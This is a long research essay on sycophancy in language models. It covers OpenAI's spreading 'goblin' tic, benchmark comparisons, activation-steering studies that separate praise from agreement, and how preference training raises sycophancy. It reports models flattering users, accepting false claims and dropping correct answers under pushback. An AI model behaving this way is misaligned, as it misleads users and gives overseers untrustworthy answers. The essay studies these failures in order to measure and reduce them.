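The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Since that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. After GPT-5.4's release, staff found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses.

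The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score replies containing the creature words higher than replies to the same task without them. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature mentions increased in replies given with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies given without it.

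"Proportion" here means the increase relative to each setting's starting rate. With invented numbers, goblin mentions might have doubled from 20 to 40 per thousand replies under Nerdy and from 0.2 to 0.4 elsewhere. Ordinary users would still have seen few goblins, but the habit had clearly spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it.

One possible reason is that both settings use the same parameters, so an adjustment made for one also affects the other. OpenAI describes a further route that needs no such leakage:

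1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the replies it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next round of training makes goblins more likely still.

At the fourth step, a model can pick up a habit without the character that produced it. A reply written in the voice of a nerdy mentor might explain a tax form well and mention a goblin in passing. If developers select the reply for its explanation, the next model learns from all of it, including the goblin. That model can learn to mention goblins without becoming nerdy, or even representing a nerdy character. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and it also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and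 pigeons as tics.

This does not rule out that the mentor's character spread. If it had, replies without the Nerdy prompt should also have become more playful or more philosophical, but OpenAI did not report whether they did. The complaints about overfamiliarity suggest that more than vocabulary may have changed in GPT-5.1, though OpenAI did not trace those complaints to the Nerdy reward.

Compliments could spread in the same way, since OpenAI also fine-tunes its assistants on replies written by existing models. Suppose users' ratings favour "what a great question" in emotional conversations, and developers later train on those conversations because the advice in them is good. The phrase can then turn up in replies about spreadsheets, where nobody had rewarded flattery. The persona view predicts the same result. To tell whether the cause was the reused replies or a change of persona, a researcher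 would have to search those replies for the phrase, or look for other traits of a flatterer that never appeared in them.

The habit of mentioning goblins was also hard to remove. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and began filtering creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. If a company withdrew a flattering model but kept its replies as training examples, the flattery could likewise return in the next model.

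## Is sycophancy one thing or several?

Training experiments start with one trait and look for others. A simpler check is whether the released assistants that praise users most also agree with them most. Some researchers have looked for praise and agreement in models' activations to see whether the two share a mechanism. Most of their results suggest that sycophancy is several things. It is less clear that this counts against the persona view.

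### Comparing released assistants

The best evidence would come from scoring many current assistants on the same prompts for factual agreement, giving way under pressure, praise and social sycophancy. Nobody seems to have published such scores for 2026 models. Most comparisons instead combine benchmarks that different groups built for different purposes.

In the best-known comparison, Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often models change their answers to maths and medical questions when those answers are disputed. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which Cheng and colleagues built to measure social sycophancy. They concluded that the two kinds of sycophancy are not correlated. Ye and colleagues cite the same reversal as a sign that the benchmarks measure different behaviours.

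This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. SycEval compared only three models, and their scores ranged only from 57% to 62%. About three-quarters of the changes it counted were from a wrong answer to a right one, so a model that accepts good corrections would look sycophantic.

Syco-bench avoids some of these problems by giving each model the same four tests. They measure how far a model sides with the user over a friend, how far its position follows the user's, whether it favours an idea because the user had it, and whether it plays along with delusions. Models differed substantially on each test, but their scores on different tests were only weakly related. Syco-bench suggests that each test may capture a separate aspect of sycophancy, or that some tests may not measure it well. For example, a model might play along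 with a delusion because it takes the conversation for a game.

Small samples are another problem. The first version of ELEPHANT covered eight models, and with that few, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two scores is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.9. A benchmark would need dozens of independently trained assistants to distinguish a weak relationship from a moderately strong one.

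If the weak correlations are real, they would count against the idea that assistants differ mainly in how flattering a character they play, because a more flattering character should raise all the scores together. But companies fix some behaviours and not others, which could produce weak correlations even among assistants that all began with the same flattering character. Ye and colleagues note that developers now train models to resist factual pushback, which could leave social sycophancy untouched. For instance, OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, yet the model still scored high on ELEPHANT.

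Even giving way under pressure may not be a single habit. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) tested models that read medical images by disputing their correct answers in several ways. Models that gave way to an expert's rebuke also tended to give way to emotional appeals (a correlation of 0.74 across models). But models that gave way more to authority tended to mimic the user less (−0.51). The positive correlation could reflect a shared mechanism, or just that weaker models are less sure of their answers and easier to sway by any method.

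### Excessive praise in newer models

The best data on praise come from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*. They measure how far the praise in a reply exceeds what the user has earned:

X = max(0, P − W)

P is the amount of praise in the reply. W is the amount warranted, which depends on how good the user's contribution is and how well one would expect that user to do. In invented units, a reply to the sourdough man might contain 1.2 units of praise when his plan warrants 0.3, an excess of 0.9. If a ten-year-old had written the same plan, it might warrant 1.0, and the excess would be only 0.2.

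By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained excessive praise, as did 15.1% of GPT-5.4's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. But when the researchers labelled a sample of replies from the first two models by hand, Claude's rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, at 18.6% against 17.0%. Since two measures of the same behaviour can rank two models differently, a reversal between measures of different behaviours is not very informative.

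Excessive praise varied more by subject than by model. Claude praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%. This is easy to explain if sycophancy is a narrow behaviour that depends on the kind of prompt. But a flattering persona might also produce this pattern if it held back when there was a right answer that the user could check.

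Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested how well ELEPHANT's scores for social sycophancy identify replies that people judge to contain excessive praise. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply with excessive praise scores higher than a randomly chosen reply without it. Random scoring would get 0.5 and perfect scoring would get 1. ELEPHANT's scores got 0.763, so they partly match people's judgments of excessive praise but miss a good deal of it.

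The researchers regard praise and social sycophancy as explicit and implicit forms of the same tendency to flatter and affirm. They may be right, but the overlap is not strong evidence for it, because the subject of the prompts alone could make the two scores rise together. The prompts ranged from arithmetic to moral dilemmas. People praise each other's insight and validate each other's feelings more when discussing dilemmas than when doing arithmetic, and models may have learned both habits from such conversations.

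### Scoring the same reply in several ways

If one tendency causes several behaviours, those behaviours should also tend to appear in the same replies. Cheng and colleagues tested this by scoring validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in each model's answers to requests for advice. Some scores were weakly correlated and others were uncorrelated, which they take as a sign that the behaviours are distinct.

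The correlations between measures may be weak partly because most answers are sycophantic by each measure, which leaves little variation to correlate. On average, the models validated the user's feelings in 76% of answers and accepted the user's framing in 90%. Two yes-or-no scores with those rates cannot have a correlation above about 0.59, even if every validating answer also accepts the framing.

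It is also unclear how much of ELEPHANT's validation score reflects sycophancy. According to *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark designed not to penalise empathy, that score flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even in a reply that then disagrees. A reply that said "I can see why you're excited, but you have left out the postage" would count. Correct replies can also get a high framing score, depending on their phrasing.

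*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that is harder to confuse with kindness. The researchers gave 11 models both sides of the same personal conflict, each told in the first person. In 48% of cases on average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong, which a warm but consistent adviser would not do. It is hard to tell whether the models that side with everyone also praise users most, because the paired test and the praise measure come from separate projects that used mostly different models.

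Other evidence suggests a common factor. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Gemini, found a correlation of 0.40 between how sycophantic and how untruthful replies were. However, one AI judge gave both scores in a single step, and 94% of replies had the lowest possible untruthfulness score. Sycophancy in a reply might have led the judge to rate it as less truthful, so the paper presents the result only as an association.

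*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people to rate conversations with chatbots. A model with three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) fitted the ratings better than a model with one. The factors were correlated, and there was evidence of a single overall quality behind them. Observers would see roughly this pattern in a flattering character with several traits. But the researchers used one chatbot designed to be highly sycophantic and another designed not to be. If the design raised agreement, flattery and excitement together, ratings of the three would rise together even if ordinary training doesn't have that effect.

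Researchers don't agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. The average ratings were very reliable, but individual experts often disagreed, with a single-rater reliability of only 0.18, where 1 would mean complete agreement. They generally rated unwarranted praise as sycophantic, and deference in tone and the avoidance of criticism as close to neutral. A researcher who leaves out tone will find it easier to divide sycophancy into a few specific habits, but may miss the trait that would reveal a persona.

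### Finding a behaviour in a model's activations

Scores for replies cannot show whether two behaviours share a mechanism. For that, researchers compare a model's activations when a behaviour is present and when it is absent. The simplest method is *difference-in-means*. It takes the average activation over replies that show the behaviour, D⁺, and subtracts the average over replies that do not, D⁻:

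w = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x⁻)

Here h(x) is the model's activation for reply x, and |D⁺| is the number of replies in D⁺. Researchers can use the resulting direction, w, as a steering vector.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works:

| Replies | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | (6, 2) and (8, 4) | (7, 3) |
| Without praise | (2, 2) and (4, 4) | (3, 3) |
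| Accepting a false claim | (3, 8) and (5, 10) | (4, 9) |
| Not accepting a false claim | (2, 1) and (4, 3) | (3, 2) |

The praise direction is (7, 3) − (3, 3) = (4, 0). The agreement direction is (4, 9) − (3, 2) = (1, 7). To compare them, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for directions at right angles:

cos = (4×1 + 0×7) / (4 × √50) ≈ 0.14

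Suppose the model's activation is (3, 3). Its score along the agreement direction is 3×1 + 3×7 = 24. Adding the praise direction gives (7, 3) and raises that score only to 28, while adding the agreement direction gives (4, 10) and raises it to 74. If the model uses these directions when it writes, a researcher could add the praise direction to make it more effusive without making it much more likely to accept false claims.

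A low cosine is unremarkable by itself. In a 4,000-dimensional space, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so almost any two unrelated properties will look separate. Steering is the more important test because it shows whether changing one behaviour also changes the other.

### Praise and agreement can move separately

In their earlier work, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues applied this method to sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. A user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, and the reply would accept or correct this, with or without a compliment. To make any compliment excessive, they introduced the user as, for example, a maths professor at Caltech.

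A language model processes text through a series of layers. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model seems to represent agreement in general first, and only later whether the claim is true. This early shared signal might help explain why, when Shapira and colleagues removed weights that supported agreement with errors, their models also became less willing to accept correct advice.

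Praise stayed separate from both kinds of agreement, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 in every layer. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters.

They then steered three of the models. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points. The right-hand column is for whichever other behaviour changed most.

| Model and vector | Change in the target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
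|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation is good but not perfect, especially when steering praise in Llama. Removing the praise direction from the activations left the researchers' ability to detect agreement intact, and vice versa.

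The praise measurement is the weakest part of the experiment. Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, then used a classifier to judge whether it was flattering. Choosing "brilliant" over "adequate" in a sentence that must describe the user is different from deciding to compliment someone who asked about a city. An agreement vector could make spontaneous compliments more common without changing the adjective. The researchers acknowledge that they had no natural benchmark for praise.

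Their tests of agreement were more realistic. On questions that tempt people into misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false suggestions 49.8% of the time. Strong steering with the agreement vector raised this to 52.7% in one direction and lowered it to 45.3% in the other, while the praise vector barely changed it (50.0%). The effect is much smaller than on the sums but still selective.

They also used SYCON-Bench, which measures how many turns a model takes to give in when a user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement, and neither vector changed its praise. Because they calculated new vectors from SYCON-Bench conversations for this test, the results don't show that accepting a wrong sum and giving in after a long argument use the same direction, only that neither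 seems to depend on praise.

Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that earlier researchers' success in steering "sycophancy" with a single vector need not mean it has a single mechanism. A vector calculated from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for all the behaviours in the mixture. In the two-number example, the average of the praise and agreement directions is (2.5, 3.5), which has a cosine of 0.58 with praise and 0.89 with agreement. Adding this average would increase both praise and agreement, even though their directions are almost at right angles.

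### Agreement about facts and agreement about opinions

Agreement may itself have several parts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (July 2026), Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. Li and colleagues use a similar division in their taxonomy, with a third category for replies that align with the user's emotions.

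Each conversation began with a user making a false claim or stating a strong opinion. The assistant corrected the claim or took a more neutral position, and the user replied with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the next reply. In one conversation, GPT-5-mini had written the assistant's first message, which correctly said that the Nile flows out of Lake Victoria. After a single objection, Gemma apologised and said it was malfunctioning.

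They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise one type of sycophantic reply, then tested them on the other type. They did the same with steering vectors. If the two types share a representation, a probe or vector made for one should work on the other.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for facts, tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
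| Probe for facts, tested on opinions (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe for opinions, tested on opinions (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe for opinions, tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Range of factual sycophancy, facts vector | 68 points | 22 points |
| Range of factual sycophancy, opinions vector | 64 points | 11 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy, opinions vector | 80 points | 59 points |
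| Range of opinion sycophancy, facts vector | 82 points | 19 points |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The two kinds of agreement look like one thing in Gemma but two in Llama. The number of parts sycophancy has may therefore vary between models, depending on how they were trained. With only two models, from different companies and of different sizes, we can't tell which difference mattered.

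The probes may partly be recognising phrases. A classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. If Gemma says "you're absolutely right" whenever it gives in, a probe that detects this phrase will transfer well between facts and opinions. The steering results are harder to explain this way, because the steering vectors changed how often Gemma gave in. Baez and colleagues also warn that their factual and opinion conversations may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

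In Llama, using a separate vector for each kind of sycophancy reduced both more than a single combined vector did. With the combined vector, the researchers could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unclear. With separate vectors, they reached 9% and 7%. This fits the separate-habits view's prediction that one correction won't fix everything, although the combined vector also helped with both.

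### Steering toward a sceptic

The vectors described so far came from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) instead tried vectors for characters, taken from a public library. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations while it plays a role and its activations as the default assistant. The library's creators did not choose any of the roles to target sycophancy.

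They tested three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three agreeable ones (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator) on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. For comparison, they made a purpose-built vector from about 2,000 questions with sycophantic and honest answers. In the main test, a user gives an opinion about philosophy and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. The score is

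log p(answer the user favours) − log p(other answer)

A score of zero means the model assigns the two answers equal probability. Gemma started at 1.01. Qwen started at 3.00, which means it typically assigned the user's answer about 20 times the probability of the alternative. The researchers chose the strength of each vector on a separate split of the sycophancy data, so the method still needed some examples of sycophancy.

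| Vector | Gemma: change in score | Gemma: change in sycophantic answers | Qwen: change in score | Qwen: change in sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

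On average, the critical roles reduced the score 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. These percentages depend on the measure, and counting the answers each model favoured gives about 103% for Gemma and 62% for Qwen. Qwen's figure is lower on this count mainly because the Judge vector changed its probabilities a lot but its choices very little.

The random vectors serve as a control, because any large disturbance might weaken a model's preference for the user's answer. In Gemma, random vectors of the same strength had little effect, and the critical roles' reductions were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations larger than the random average. In Qwen, the random vectors produced about 39% of the critical roles' average reduction, and they varied so much that the roles' reductions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the random average. The purpose-built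 vector's effect in Qwen wasn't clearly distinguishable from that of the random vectors either. Kelkar and colleagues accept that part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in almost any direction.

Gemma's result has a different weakness. All four non-random vectors in the table reduced its sycophantic answers from about 60% to between 50% and 51%, but Gemma strongly favours whichever answer is labelled A. Because the test presents every question in both orders, a model that always chose A would score exactly 50% without having become any more independent. The change in probabilities suggests that the vectors did more than push Gemma toward A, but the count of answers cannot show this.

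If sycophancy depended on the character a model plays, agreeable roles should make the models more sycophantic. In Gemma, these roles changed the sycophancy score by only 0.03 on average, and the Peacekeeper slightly reduced it. Qwen was a poor test because it already chose the user's answer 84% of the time. The Pacifist vector also made Qwen get stuck in loops about "the truth that is the truth", and the researchers ended up steering it away from the other two agreeable roles.

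This differs from Shah and colleagues' finding that, in most small models, agreeable characters agree more when the model is prompted to play them. But they also found that most characters agreed less than the default assistant. If the default assistant is already unusually agreeable, steering it toward a peacemaker may not raise its agreement much, while steering it toward a sceptic would lower it. The steering experiment did not compare the two starting points directly, so this is only one way to reconcile the results.

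### Why this does not show a property of the persona

An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate*, on the ICML website, concluded that sycophancy is better understood as a "persona-level property" than as a single steerable direction. The later full text rightly drops this conclusion.

The experiment measured one behaviour, choosing the answer that matched the user's opinion. To show that sycophancy belongs to a persona, the researchers would have needed to find that the Skeptic vector also reduced praise, validation and agreement with factual errors in free conversation. They did not measure praise, and they checked facts only to see whether the vectors made Qwen wrongly disagree. Qwen got all 16 factual questions right without steering, so that check could not show an improvement.

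Reducing a behaviour with a character vector also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Suppose training had taught Qwen a narrow reflex to pick the answer that matches a user's biography. A vector that made disagreement more likely in general would weaken that reflex, even though the reflex had nothing to do with a flattering character.

Some results fit the role names poorly. Kelkar and colleagues also tried vectors for a Scientist and a Contrarian. Steering toward these roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it. Making Qwen less like a contrarian lowered its score by 2.27, which is hard to explain by the character itself, since a contrarian should disagree more. The researchers left both roles out of the main averages because of this reversal. In Gemma, the Judge vector was also closer to the Peacekeeper (cosine 0.65) than to either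 of the other two critical roles, though only the Judge clearly reduced sycophancy.

The geometry doesn't settle the question either, because two directions can be nearly at right angles in one layer and still affect the same later mechanism. Every role vector had a cosine below 0.17 in absolute value with the purpose-built vector. Kelkar and colleagues cited this in their earlier abstract as support for the persona reading, but now say only that the vectors are geometrically different.

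The full text also withdrew the abstract's claim that the roles, unlike the purpose-built vector, kept the model accurate when the user was right. The claim rested on a keyword count that had marked some correct answers as evasive. When an AI reviewer graded the content instead, the Skeptic, Judge and purpose-built vectors all scored 16 out of 16.

### Can one character have separable traits?

The steering experiments rule out a very simple persona view, in which one quantity inside the model directly sets how much it praises and how much it agrees. A more plausible version has a flattering character that influences both behaviours, each of which also has causes of its own. With F for the strength of that character, this could be written as

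praise = F + p
agreement = F + g

where p and g stand for everything that affects only one of the behaviours. In invented numbers, let F be 2 and let p and g both be 1, so that praise and agreement are both 3. A steering vector that lowers p by 3 removes the praise and leaves agreement at 3, exactly as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments. Training that raised F to 4 would still increase both to 5.

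The angle between the praise and agreement directions limits how large a shared part could be, at least where those researchers looked. Suppose both directions, scaled to length 1, have a component of size f along a "flatterer" direction, and their remaining components are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the two directions is then f². A cosine below 0.2 means that f is below about 0.45, which leaves room for a modest shared part but not a dominant one.

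They may also have looked in the wrong place, because they read the activations at the end of each reply, after the model had processed both the compliment and the answer. Marks and colleagues' reward-model sycophant and OpenAI's misaligned models both had features connected with the assistant's character at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. If a flattering character exists, it might be easiest to find there, since by the end of a reply the model may mainly represent what the text contains.

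This makes the persona view harder to refute, and the view would become untestable if its defenders could always say that the character is somewhere nobody has looked. Training one trait at a time is a fairer test. A researcher could train two copies of the same ordinary assistant, one to accept false claims in plain, unflattering language and the other to praise excessively while correcting every error. If praise and agreement come from the same character, each copy should pick up some of the other's trait.

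Evidence that training a model for either warmth or agreement increases both would be more informative than the existing results. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only whether training for warmth increases agreement, and nobody has shown that training for agreement makes a model warmer. A third copy of the model, trained on accurate replies that are equally long and equally plain, would show how much of any change came from fine-tuning itself.

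Even then, something other than a character could link the two traits. Fine-tuning might make the model more compliant in general, or the early signal for agreement might affect praise in a way current measurements miss. To check, the researcher could look for a flatterer direction in the original assistant and block it during training, as Nadaf did with reckless and careful speakers. The most convincing result would be a model that still learned to accept false claims without also starting to praise people. If blocking the direction stopped the model from learning either behaviour, as happened in Nadaf's experiment, the cause of the spread would remain uncertain.

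## How does ordinary training make an assistant sycophantic?

Commercial assistants become sycophantic even though no developer intends this. How this happens bears on the three views. The model may have learned agreement as a habit if the training data contain many examples in which an agreeable reply was preferred, but if there are no such examples, training must have changed something more general.

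### The approval explanation

The older explanation is that people like agreement and training passes this preference on to the assistant. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes favoured an agreeable answer over a correct one. Matching the user's beliefs made a reply more likely to be preferred, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training is a version of the same explanation.

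Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training should make such a bias worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is a different team from the one that removed weights supporting agreement.) Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the reply's reward, and let β be how hard training pushes toward high rewards. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rate of agreement changes by

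Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the replies the model gave before this training. It is positive if agreeing replies tend to earn more. When β is small, one only has to compare the average reward for agreeing with the average reward for correcting.

Suppose that before training the model accepts the sourdough man's figure of two million in 20% of its replies, and that e^(βr) is 1.5 for those replies and 1 for replies that correct him. Then Z is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, and training raises the share of accepting replies to 0.3 / 1.1, or 27%. Doubling β squares both values of e^(βr) and raises the share to 36%. But if the model never accepted the figure before training, it would not start, because this kind of training only reweights replies the model already gives.

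Agreeable replies can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average, because reward models usually work in log-odds, which give lopsided results much more weight than narrow ones. If agreeable replies win nine of ten match-ups with 55% of the votes and lose the other with 5%, their average log-odds are about −0.11, so the reward model will favour correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues had a model answer factual questions on which a user had pressed a wrong view, writing 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but a model trained with reinforcement learning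 still became more sycophantic overall.

The same formula works for compliments if A counts those instead, so it is a natural way to express the separate-habits view mathematically. But the theory assumes that training can adjust the replies to one prompt without affecting the replies to any other. We therefore can't use it to predict whether rewarding agreement would also increase praise.

### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

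*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in three public datasets of human choices. An AI grader scored how agreeable each reply was and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
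|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a strong preference for replies that support bad moral claims. Its voters judge replies to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs-up. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that this arrangement makes the bias worse, because the rater is likely to share any misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in so many other ways that it is only weak evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of this data, so their results don't show how much sycophancy it would produce. Even if raters favoured agreement only when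 the user was right, a model might still learn that agreement is rewarded.

AI raters can introduce a bias of their own. The researchers picked 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude wrote one scoring guide that favoured it and one that favoured its opposite, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on each guide's scores. The models whose guides favoured the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others, and their rate was higher in all 20 pairs. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the rate was higher in some pairs and lower in others.

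Supportiveness produced the largest difference, about six points. The judge's guide for that trait included an instruction to reward replies that "validate their views", so the training rewarded agreement directly rather than increasing it as a side effect of another trait.

An assistant can also become more sycophantic without further training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so most of the effect seems to come from tailoring the reply to the user. This fits Marks and colleagues' idea of a system that picks a character for each user better than the idea of a single character that flatters everyone alike.

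### Agreement can grow without a reward for it

In all these cases the raters or judges favoured agreement at least some of the time. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that agreement can also grow when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included somebody's suggested answer, which did not affect the score.

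When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test, but it did not when they were right only 10% or 25% of the time. There were four options, so being right 25% of the time is no better than guessing.

They describe the change in any trait over one training step with an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

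ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a given reply shows it, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that reply's probability. A trait grows if it tends to occur in the replies that training makes more likely, whatever the reason. Soubki and colleagues compare this to a Soviet experiment in which geneticists bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears.

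This means the separate-habits view can also explain why a trait grows without being directly rewarded. Even if a company never rewarded compliments themselves, they would have become more common if the helpful replies it rewarded often happened to contain them. An unrewarded trait that rises after training is therefore weaker evidence for a persona than it seems, unless researchers know that the trait was no more common in the rewarded replies than elsewhere.

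### Sycophancy from neutral data

Blank, Ying and colleagues came close to meeting that condition in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026. They studied OLMo-3-7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. After supervised fine-tuning, the model abandoned 12% of its correct answers. After preference training with DPO, it abandoned 32%, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, barely changed that figure.

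The preference data contained about 260,000 pairs of replies. In nearly half the pairs, the preferred reply came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the large model's reply would be better. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models.

Blank and colleagues searched these pairs and found no overt examples of the sycophantic behaviour they were testing. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred reply only 10.6% of the time. According to the approval explanation, training on this data should have made the model slightly less sycophantic.

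The important difference was between the two models that wrote the replies, which the researchers call teachers. In the same test, Qwen3-32B dropped 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B dropped 0.6%. The researchers trained 15 new students on replies from different pairs of teachers and compared each student's rate with

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the rate for the teacher that wrote the preferred replies and s_R is the rate for the other. This number accounted for 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). The log-ratio comes from the way DPO works. It trains the student to favour text that is more probable from one teacher than from the other, so the student learns the difference between them.

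| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 32% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 35–38% |
| The same replies with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on the pairs GPT-4.1 judged | 21% |
| Imitating the preferred replies, with no rejected ones | 21% |

(The paper gives two figures for the third row.) Six other training methods that contrast good replies with bad ones raised sycophancy at least as much as the original DPO training.

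The ratio doesn't predict every result. In the OLMo-2 family, the smaller model is the more sycophantic teacher, and preferring its replies produced the more sycophantic student, as the ratio predicts. But Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and preferring its replies still doubled the student's rate, to 24.5%. Another difference between large and small models probably matters too.

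The student with the swapped labels became worse in general, answering 39% of a broad set of questions correctly, compared with 58% for the student with the original labels. It may have kept its answers because it had become less responsive to users rather than more honest.

### Why this is not simple copying

Removing 60,000 training pairs did not reduce OLMo's sycophancy, which suggests that the behaviour did not come from a few thousand bad examples. To choose which pairs to remove, the researchers calculated how the model's activations had changed during DPO and ranked the pairs by how closely each matched that change. When the method's inventors used it to filter out 30,000 pairs, a different unwanted behaviour fell by 63%.

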